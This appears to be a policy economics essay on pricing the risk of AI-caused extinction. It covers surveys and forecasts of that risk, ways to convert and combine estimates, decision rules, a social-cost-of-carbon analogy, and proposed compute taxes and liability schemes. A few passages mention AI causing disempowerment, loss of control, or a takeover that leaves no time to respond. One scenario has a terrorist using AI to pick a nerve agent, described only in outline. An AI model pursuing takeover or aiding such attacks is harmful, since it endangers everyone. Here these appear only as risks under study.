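The largest surveys come from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the details behind the medians of 5 and 10 per cent that Leigh's lecture cites. In October 2023, random subsets of the 2,778 researchers each answered one of three questions about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question was whether future AI advances would cause this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean for that question as 16.2 per cent. The median was 10 per cent when the question was whether people's inability to control AI would cause it. A third version covered only the next 100 years and had a median of 5 per cent.

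The second result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The wording of the questions probably caused the difference, so the survey can't show whether researchers believe the probability is 5 or 10 per cent.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says the median answer to the first question had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean reached 18.3 per cent. Only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 people invited replied. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

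The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, instead had participants argue in teams and write down their reasons. Hadshar reports the results of its 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. In May and June 2026 the institute asked another panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans.

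| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction: AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people: superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of people: AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| The same, if progress is slow: experts, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
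| The same, if progress is rapid: experts, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Disagreement about whether very capable AI would arrive explains some, but not most, of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. In a follow-up survey, both groups estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, so the experts' figure was still six times as high.

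It is hard to say which group to trust. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved quickly, and they finished their forecasts a month before ChatGPT appeared. Experts know the technology, but people who worry about AI may be more likely to study its dangers or to answer a survey about them. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject, for example, gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent before it began.

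Some people give a ten-year figure directly. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

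*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the survey question. The median was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence because the models were trained on much of the same text, which probably included reports of the earlier surveys.

### Which disaster the percentage refers to

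The damage formula multiplies a probability by a number of deaths, so both must describe the same event. Because the AI Impacts surveys combine extinction with disempowerment, an analyst who uses their figures for extinction should first multiply them by the share she attributes to extinction, and report that share.

Some alarming percentages concern much smaller events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe in this case could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy.

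The tournament separated extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, from lesser catastrophes. The experts' medians imply a 3 per cent chance by 2100 that nearly everyone dies and a further 9 per cent chance that between a tenth and nearly all of humanity dies. The expected share of humanity killed is therefore roughly between 3.9 and 12 per cent. At the low end, lesser catastrophes account for 0.9 of the 3.9 points, so counting only extinction would leave out at least 23 per cent of the expected deaths.

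### Turning a century into ten years

The running case covers ten years, but most published figures cover a century or have no deadline. If the yearly risk is constant, a probability P over T years converts to ten years like this:

ten-year probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(10 ÷ T)

A 10 per cent risk over a century becomes 1.05 per cent over ten years. An analyst who used the century figure for a ten-year period would overstate the expected damage almost tenfold.

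However, the yearly risk is unlikely to be constant. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent risk by 2100 were spread evenly, about 0.04 per cent would fall before the end of 2030. Their actual forecast for 2030 was 400 times lower, because they expected nearly all the danger to come after that. When forecasters give forecasts for several dates, it is better to spread the risk evenly only between neighbouring dates. For the ten years from late 2026, this method gives a risk of about 0.009 per cent for the superforecasters and 0.32 per cent for the experts. The 2026 panel's forecasts for a catastrophe that kills over 10 per cent of people convert to 0.35 per cent if progress is slow and 2.2 per cent if it is rapid.

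A probability with no deadline needs an assumption about timing. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 28 per cent by 2036. If a catastrophe would follow immediately, roughly 28 per cent of the total risk comes by 2036, which reduces the median estimate from 5 per cent to 1.4 per cent. If it would take another ten years, the estimate for 2036 is below 0.5 per cent.

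The conversion can reverse a recommendation. With consistent units, optimal safety spending in Jones's model is 8.3 per cent of GDP if the ten-year risk is 5 per cent, but zero if it is 1.4 per cent. The newer median of 10 per cent converts to 2.8 per cent on the same assumptions, just above the risk at which optimal spending rises above zero.

These figures cover all AI development, whereas a charge on one release should be based on the risk that release adds. They can still serve as a check on the 1 in 10,000 used for a single decision in the running case. On the superforecasters' figures, the total risk of extinction from AI over the decade is slightly lower than that.

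### Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose three experts put the ten-year risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The simplest way to combine their estimates is to average the probabilities:

(0.1% + 1% + 10%) ÷ 3 = 3.7%

The highest estimate makes up 90 per cent of this total. The average would rise to 7 per cent if the most worried expert moved from 10 to 20 per cent, but it would fall by only 0.03 percentage points if the least worried expert moved from 0.1 per cent to zero.

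The usual alternative is to average the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The three experts' odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.1111. The analyst takes their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, and converts it back to a probability:

(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.1111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0104, or 1.03%

An arithmetic average of the odds would give 3.9 per cent, which does not help. The geometric mean treats odds ten times higher and ten times lower as equally large disagreements, but very low estimates can dominate it. If the least worried expert said 0.001 per cent, the result would fall to 0.22 per cent, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

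The right way to combine the experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If each has a different theory of how AI works, and each theory has a one-in-three chance of being right, the probability of extinction is the plain average, 3.7 per cent. Most of that probability comes from the case in which the most worried expert is right. If the experts are instead making noisy guesses from the same evidence, the geometric mean is usually better, because it keeps one wild guess from determining the result. The plain average implies about 12.6 million expected American deaths, and the geometric mean about 3.5 million.

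The difference can be larger in real disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, in which the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Averaging the two gives 10.1 per cent, close to the 10 per cent it would give if the sceptics had said zero. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 per cent. An analyst should report both results, and should convert every estimate to the same event and time span before combining them.

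### When the expected loss has no limit

Averaging assumes that the expected loss is a finite number. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published a result about climate change, the dismal theorem, in which it is not. His reasoning has three steps:

1. The poorer people become, the more an extra dollar is worth to them. With gamma at 2, its value rises a hundredfold each time consumption falls tenfold, and it has no upper limit.
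2. Past records contain few or no extreme losses, so nobody knows how quickly their probability falls as they get larger. An analyst who allows for this ignorance ends up with a "fat tail", in which the probability falls slowly.
3. If the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls, ever worse outcomes add ever more to the total.

The table shows this with invented probabilities:

| Consumption left | Probability | Value of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Probability × value |
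|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| A hundredth | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| A thousandth | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |

The last column keeps growing, so the sum is infinite, and society should sacrifice almost everything now to guarantee people a little more later. The sum would be finite only if each tenfold fall in consumption were more than 10^gamma times less likely than the one before, or 100 times here. The expected loss of welfare is infinite under a slightly stricter condition, which the example also meets: each fall is no more than 10^(gamma − 1) times less likely than the one before.

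William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that society should pay almost any price to avoid an extremely small chance of ruin, such as from an asteroid, and no society behaves that way. He also pointed out that people can change course as they learn more about the climate. That is less reassuring for AI, because a takeover might leave no time to respond.

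Robert Pindyck objected to the first step. He argued that the value of an extra dollar must have some upper limit, and that with any such limit the total is finite, however fat the tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one if it assigns a higher probability to moderately bad outcomes.

A finite value on survival has the same effect. In Jones's formula, losing a year of life costs about six years of consumption. If nothing can be worse than extinction, no row in the table can cost more than that. The probabilities in the full series add up to 1 in 900, so the expected loss is at most 6 ÷ 900, or 0.67 per cent of consumption. In general:

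expected damage ≤ probability of any catastrophe × value of everyone's survival

At $10 million per death, the deaths of all Americans now alive would be valued at $3.4 quadrillion, so the running case's damage to them cannot exceed $340 billion. Weitzman accepted that a limit makes the answer finite, but objected that the answer then depends heavily on a limit nobody knows. This objection is strongest for analysts who count future people, because estimates of how many there could be range from 10^14 to 10^52.

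### Writing the scenarios first

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that analysts ask for probabilities too early. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who relies on past events leaves out the other two groups, and she cannot assign a probability to a catastrophe she has never imagined.

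They propose that one team write detailed stories of how an AI catastrophe could unfold, including the points at which someone could have stopped it. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate each story's probability and cost, and update those estimates as real events occur. An agency would combine the results, publish them and commission the next story. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to choose a nerve agent, makes it in a school or company laboratory and spreads it on New York subway trains.

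The model for this is an exercise in US terrorism insurance. The government describes an imaginary attack to insurers, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks how much they would have to pay.

That exercise mainly asks for losses, so it is a good precedent for estimating them but a poor one for estimating probabilities. Underwriters price fires and storms well partly because they can check their estimates against claims, which they could never do for extinction. A vivid story may also seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since a story that needs ten unlikely steps seems less plausible once someone has written them down. They support their proposal with a mathematical model rather than a trial, and they assume a finite expected loss, so they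 do not answer Weitzman.

The method would at least address a complaint by Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Nobody can disprove "10 per cent within a decade" while humanity survives, but experts can test whether a particular step in a story is possible.

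### Deciding without a probability

Some economists and philosophers think governments should stop calculating expected values when probabilities are this uncertain. Under a strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If only releasing the AI could cause extinction, the developer must wait, however small the risk and however long the delay. But if an engineered virus could also kill everyone, and the AI might have stopped it, releasing and waiting have the same worst outcome, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

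Minimax regret compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight, then picks the option with the smallest possible regret. The table applies it to the running case, counting only American lives and assuming that three months of tests would remove the danger:

| | If the release would cause extinction | If the release is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Regret from releasing now | about $3.4 quadrillion | 0 |
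| Regret from waiting | 0 | $5 billion |

Under this rule, the analyst chooses to wait, and would make the same choice if waiting cost $3 quadrillion and the chance of extinction were one in a trillion. Like precaution, the rule also depends on which outcomes the analyst includes. Putting extinction by AI in the table but leaving out extinction by an alien invasion is itself a judgement about probability.

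Break-even analysis is more useful. The analyst calculates how much a policy would have to lower the probability to be worth its cost, then asks whether that much is believable:

break-even cut in probability = cost of the policy ÷ loss if the catastrophe happens

The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 recommends this kind of threshold test when agencies cannot quantify an important benefit. The Department of Homeland Security has used it to evaluate counterterrorism rules.

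Take an invented rule that requires six months of testing for every frontier AI system, at a cost of 0.1 per cent of US GDP a year. Over ten years that comes to $310 billion. Leaving out discounting, the break-even is:

$310 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.009 percentage points

That is about 1 in 11,000. The next table shows what share of the ten-year risk of extinction the rule would have to remove:

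| Ten-year risk of extinction | Share the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.009%, superforecasters in 2022 | slightly more than all of it |
| 0.32%, AI experts in 2022 | 2.8% |
| 1.03%, three estimates combined by odds | 0.9% |
| 3.7%, the same estimates averaged | 0.25% |
| 10%, the lower end of Hubinger's estimate | 0.09% |

A government that trusts the superforecasters' estimate and counts only American lives should reject the rule. On all the other estimates, the rule passes if testing prevents at least one extinction in 35. Officials who believe testing is that effective do not need to choose between 0.32 and 10 per cent, or between the two ways of averaging. If the government values every life in the world at $10 million, the rule passes even on the superforecasters' estimate, provided it removes about 4 per cent of the risk.

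## Building a cost per unit of AI development on the model of the social cost of carbon

A tax on AI development requires a unit that officials can count, as well as a probability of extinction and a value for each death. For carbon dioxide, the unit is the tonne. The social cost of carbon is the estimated harm, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne, and a government can charge that amount as a tax or use it to compare the harm a rule would prevent with the rule's cost. A similar figure for AI would give the harm from one more unit of AI development.

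### How economists price a tonne

EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) describes the calculation in four steps:

1. Project the world's population, income and emissions to the year 2300. Nobody knows how these will change, so EPA draws on many possible futures.
2. Run a climate model for each future with and without some extra carbon dioxide in a given year. The difference is the warming that the extra gas causes.
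3. Convert that warming, and the rise in sea level, into yearly damage in dollars, including deaths.
4. Discount each year's damage back to the year of the emission and add up the results.

In symbols, the cost of one tonne is the average, over 10,000 runs, of

Σ extra damage in year t × e^(−impatience × t) × u′(c_t) ÷ u′(c_0)

Here c_t is consumption per person in year t and c_0 is consumption per person today. The last ratio compares the value of a dollar to people then and now, so damage counts for more in runs where future people are poor.

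EPA uses three discount rates, which apply to the near future and decline later. The values below are in 2020 dollars per tonne:

| Year of emission | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2030 | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |

The social cost of carbon rises over time because later emissions do more damage in a world already under more stress, and because people will be richer and will pay more to avoid damage.

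Each value averages three models of damage. Two of them, called DSCIM and GIVE, add up separate kinds of harm, and the third summarises published studies. For a tonne emitted in 2030, at the 2 per cent rate, the first two give this breakdown:

| Kind of damage | DSCIM | GIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | $179 | $104 |
| Lost work | $47 | not covered |
| Agriculture | $4 | $103 |
| Energy | −$4 | $10 |
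| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
| Total in EPA's table | $233 | $219 |

Deaths make up 77 per cent of the total in DSCIM and 47 per cent in GIVE. The closeness of the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures for agriculture differ by a factor of 25.

EPA thinks its estimates of the social cost of carbon are probably too low. The models leave out wildfires, most infectious disease and many of the sudden changes known as tipping points. EPA cites work by Dietz and colleagues in which eight tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25 per cent on average.

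### What has happened to the figure since 2025

An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the group of agencies that had produced earlier official estimates of the social cost of carbon. In May 2025 a White House memo, Clark (2025), *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies to stop valuing climate damage and said the occasions for such estimates would be "few to none". Even if a court makes an agency count its emissions, Clark tells it not to put a dollar value on them, because he considers the uncertainties too great. The uncertainties he lists include population growth, economic growth and the discount rate, and an estimate for AI would need figures for all three.

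In February 2026 EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, according to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *EPA’s Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026), by two lawyers who oppose the repeal, points out that EPA's own analysis shows a net cost of $180 billion, because the advertised savings of $1.3 trillion are smaller than the nearly $1.5 trillion that the repeal will cost in fuel, repairs and other items. Those figures leave out climate damage, which the lawyers put at $87 billion a year.

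In September 2026 EPA also repealed most of its carbon limits for power plants. EPA estimated the savings at $160 billion, according to *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. When EPA proposed the repeal in June 2025, its analysis put no dollar value on the added climate damage, Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*.

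A federal appeals court had rejected Clark's kind of reasoning in 2008, after the Department of Transportation left carbon out of a fuel economy rule. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value of cutting emissions "is certainly not zero". A supporter of an official figure for AI could cite that ruling, but only by analogy, because it concerned a fuel economy law.

### Matching each step to AI

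| Step for carbon | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| One more tonne | More computing power, one more training run, or a month of faster progress |
| Projected population, income and emissions | Projected population, income and AI development |
| Climate model | A model of how the extra unit changes the probability of extinction |
| Damage function | Number of deaths × value per death |
| Discounting | The same |

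Computing power, or compute, is the easiest unit to count. Officials could tax chips or the arithmetic operations they perform. But a chip used to answer customers' questions would be taxed the same as one used to train a more dangerous model, and better methods let developers do more each year with the same hardware.

A training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, is closer to the point where new abilities appear. But runs vary enormously in size, and a developer who owed tax on each run would combine several into one. A month of faster progress is closer still to the harm, because it leaves a month less for safety research, but no meter or invoice records it.

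The cost of any unit of AI development is the expected damage it adds. One such unit is a month of faster progress. Suppose launching a superintelligent AI today would carry a 5 per cent risk of extinction, and safety research lowers this risk by a tenth each year, which is one of the cases in Bostrom's model. Launching a month earlier then adds 0.044 percentage points to the risk. If the lives of all Americans are valued at $3.4 quadrillion, the month costs about $1.5 trillion, before discounting and before subtracting any benefits of having the technology sooner. If safety research lowers the risk by only a hundredth each year, the month costs $142 billion.

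AI has no counterpart to the climate model. Climate models use physics to estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide raises the temperature, and researchers can test them against past warming. Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities describe how AI might lead to extinction, but nobody has data on how much one more chip would change any of them.

The last two steps are easier for AI than for carbon. Deaths dominate the total cost of an extinction, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate lost crops or flooded coasts. The discount rate also matters less. Lowering it from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent nearly triples the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, but raises the weight of a death ten years from now by only 10 per cent. The discount rate loses this advantage if the analyst also counts later generations.

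### Units that are not interchangeable

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but the first AI developer to reach a dangerous capability probably adds more risk than the second, because the danger already exists by the time the second reaches it.

EPA assigns a different cost to each greenhouse gas. At a 2 per cent discount rate, a tonne emitted in 2020 costs $190 for carbon dioxide, $1,600 for methane and $54,000 for nitrous oxide. An AI regulator could likewise set a high rate for training the largest models, a low one for running existing products and none for safety research. But the regulator would be guessing at the ratios between those rates, whereas scientists can measure how much heat each gas traps.

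A harder problem arises when either of two developers could cause the same catastrophe. In this invented example, each developer gains $100 billion from a release, and the damage covers American deaths only:

| | One releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of extinction | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| Expected damage | $340 billion | $408 billion |
| Developers' gains | $100 billion | $200 billion |
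| Net loss to society | $240 billion | $208 billion |

Society is best off if neither releases. Suppose the government taxes each developer on the harm its own release adds. If both are releasing, stopping either one lowers the damage by only $68 billion, so each pays $68 billion, keeps $32 billion and carries on. If neither is releasing, the first to do so would owe $340 billion, so neither starts. The same tax can therefore result in both developers releasing or neither, and if both already are, it gives neither a reason to stop.

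Some developers already consider whether AI would advance without them. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes Elon Musk as saying that he had been "dragging [his] feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that the technology was coming whether he took part or not.

### A harm with no record and no second chance

Economists estimate deaths from warming by comparing death rates in hot and cool years and places. No comparable record exists for AI extinction, so the probability itself would have to come from expert opinion. Climate models also go well beyond the evidence when they estimate damage at temperatures humans have never experienced, as defenders of an AI figure can point out, but those models at least start from measured effects of heat.

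Extinction is also a single event, while climate damage builds up over decades. A government that sets its carbon tax too low can watch the damage grow and raise the rate. A tax on AI development could still charge developers for the expected damage before any harm occurs, but the government would not notice an error in the rate until it was too late to correct it.

Rare events also cause a problem for simulation. The earlier interagency group ran each of its three climate models 10,000 times and discarded the extreme results before averaging, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 runs would contain one extinction on average. Discarding the extreme results would remove it, leaving an estimate of zero for the cost of extinction.

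When harm rises sharply at a threshold, economists usually prefer a limit on quantity to a tax, because a tax set slightly too low lets the industry pass the threshold. For the same reason, a limit on compute would suit AI better than a tax if the threshold were known, but no one knows where it is.

### An average cost from expert opinion

Robert Pindyck thinks the climate models are too unreliable to produce a cost per tonne. Pindyck (2019), which grew out of the working paper *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2016), skips them and relies on a survey. He asks experts how likely various economic outcomes are, including a loss of 20 per cent or more of GDP, without asking what would cause them. He then asks how far emissions would have to fall to avert an extreme outcome. The result is an average cost:

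average cost per tonne = present value of the expected loss ÷ tonnes that must be cut to avert it

Pindyck's estimates came to $200 a tonne or more, but experts' answers varied widely. Removing outliers and keeping only the most confident experts lowered the figure to between $80 and $100.

The same method could easily be applied to AI. Suppose developers plan to spend $10 trillion on frontier AI over ten years, and experts say that halving this spending would remove the danger. In 2022, AI experts put the ten-year risk of extinction at about 0.32 per cent, which makes the expected loss of American lives $10.9 trillion. Dividing that loss by the $5 trillion cut gives an average cost of $2.18 per dollar of spending. Using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.009 per cent, the average cost is 6 cents.

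An average cost would also help with the two developers. If both release, each pays half of the $408 billion, or $204 billion, which is more than the $100 billion it gains, so both would stop. But if one is abroad and beyond the government's reach, the average charge is too high for the other. The second developer's release would gain $100 billion and add only $68 billion of damage, so society would lose $32 billion by stopping it.

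Pindyck's second question is harder to answer for AI than for carbon. Cutting emissions reliably limits warming, but some experts would say no cut in spending can make AI safe, because cheaper methods would soon do the same work. Others would say the danger depends on how carefully developers spend the money. Their answers would not refer to the same thing, so an average would mean little.

### A price set to meet a target

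The economists Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor prefer to start from a limit on warming, such as 2°C, and find the carbon price that would keep the world within it. They think the usual models handle extreme risks too poorly to rely on. This approach needs no estimate of damage, because the price depends only on what it costs companies to cut emissions. EPA warns that such a price helps officials find the cheapest way to meet a target but cannot be used as the value of the harm from a tonne of emissions in a cost-benefit analysis.

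An AI version could start with a maximum acceptable risk, for example a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction per decade. Nobody can observe that probability, so the government would need a target it can measure, such as the growth of frontier compute. Suppose it wants companies to buy 20 per cent less compute than they plan. If a 1 per cent rise in price lowers purchases by 0.5 per cent, the tax must be roughly 40 per cent, or $0.40 per dollar spent on compute. If the same price rise lowers purchases by 1.5 per cent, a tax of roughly 13 per cent is enough.

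These rates do not depend on the value of a life or the probability of extinction, but the choice of target still implies assumptions about both. If a year's purchases of $725 billion raise the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000, a tax of $0.40 per dollar implies a value of about $8.5 million per expected American death, and a tax of $0.13 implies less than $3 million.

Climate targets also have some political backing. Pindyck (2016), in *Taxes, Targets, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, compares the 2°C limit to a bargain between polluters and the people they harm. AI has no agreed target. Scientists can also estimate how many tonnes of emissions are compatible with 2°C far better than anyone can estimate how much compute is compatible with a given risk of extinction. The method is therefore most useful after a government has decided, on other grounds, how much to slow the industry.

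### Turning the running case into a tax rate

The simplest conversion divides a year's expected damage by a year's spending. Suppose that a year of frontier development, rather than one decision, adds the running case's 1 in 10,000. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The rates are then:

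$340 billion ÷ $725 billion ≈ $0.47 per dollar for American deaths

$8.2 trillion ÷ $725 billion ≈ $11 per dollar for all deaths

On a chip with a round price of $30,000, the tax would be about $14,000 or $339,000.

The $725 billion figure is out of date. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). Alphabet has raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). Even if the four companies spent $800 billion, the rates would fall only to $0.43 and $10.25.

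The probability matters much more. The next table keeps spending at $725 billion and spreads two ten-year forecasts evenly over the decade:

| Risk added in a year | Tax per dollar, American deaths | Tax per dollar, all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0009%, superforecasters in 2022 | $0.04 | $1.02 |
| 0.01%, running case | $0.47 | $11 |
| 0.032%, AI experts in 2022 | $1.50 | $36 |

These rates are averages, but a corrective tax should equal the harm from the next dollar of spending. Much of the $725 billion pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud storage and running existing AI products. Suppose $600 billion of it adds no risk, and the other $125 billion, spent on training more capable models, adds all of it. Counting only domestic harm, the right tax would then be $2.72 per dollar spent on training and zero on the rest. A uniform tax of $0.47 per dollar would discourage much harmless investment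 while charging for less than a fifth of the harm from training.

A tax on spending also gives companies no reason to be careful. In the running case, three months of tests would remove the added risk, but the developer would owe the same tax on its chips whether or not it ran the tests. The government could refund part of the tax to developers who test their systems well, but to set the refund, it would have to estimate how much each test lowers the risk, which is the estimate that a tax on chips was meant to avoid.

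The average is still a useful rough check on proposals. A 1 per cent tax is far below the running case's rate even if only American deaths count, so a government that believed the 1 in 10,000 figure could not object that the tax exceeded the harm.

### Taxes and liability proposals

Jones's suggestion of a tax on graphics processors is the closest match to a carbon tax. Most other proposals address different harms. Faivre and Cen describe a Virginia tax on data centres' electricity use and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would require large AI companies to make a one-time contribution of stock to start a public fund, neither of which charges for the risk of catastrophe.

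*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The provider would collect it at the point of sale, and cloud companies would check the count. The tax is meant to replace revenue that governments lose when AI displaces workers, and the 10 per cent rate in the paper is only an illustration. A tax on tokens sold would not cover a dangerous model that a developer used only inside its own laboratory.

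Irwin and colleagues also consider a tax on arithmetic operations, which they rate as easy to audit but more likely to hold back innovation. For catastrophic risk, holding back innovation could be an advantage, since a corrective tax is supposed to slow the dangerous part of development.

Any of these taxes would have practical strengths. Tax offices already know how to assess and collect money from large companies, and Faivre and Cen note that the US Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, while most other laws need more votes. The main weakness is that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes.

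A government could also start with a low rate and adjust it later. A 2013 Cato Institute article recommends this for carbon because the social cost is uncertain but almost all economists agree that it is positive. A 1% tax on the four companies' capital spending would raise $7.25 billion a year, more than four times what the US government has typically committed to AI contracts and grants. The argument is weaker for AI than for carbon, because people who expect AI to bring large benefits that developers can't charge for may think the right policy is no tax or even a subsidy.

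Friedman would use liability instead. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the harm, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its compute, model size and AI revenue. For example, suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes $2 trillion of damage, and the three other developers have risk scores of 5, 3 and 2. Those three would owe $500 billion, $300 billion and $200 billion of the remaining $1 trillion. Friedman expects this to make companies watch one another and share safety tools.

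Friedman gives no dollar rate for catastrophic risk. His scheme does not need one, because the shares depend only on how the companies compare and a court would measure the damage after it happened. He considers the objection that companies would take more risks if their rivals shared the cost. His main answer is that the rivals should pay only after the company at fault has run out of money.

The scheme would work best for disasters that most people survive. If four companies worth $1 trillion each shared liability, they could together pay a quarter of the $16 trillion that Covid is estimated to have cost the United States, whereas the company at fault could pay only a sixteenth alone. Liability gives developers no additional reason to avoid extinction, because no court would be left to enforce it.
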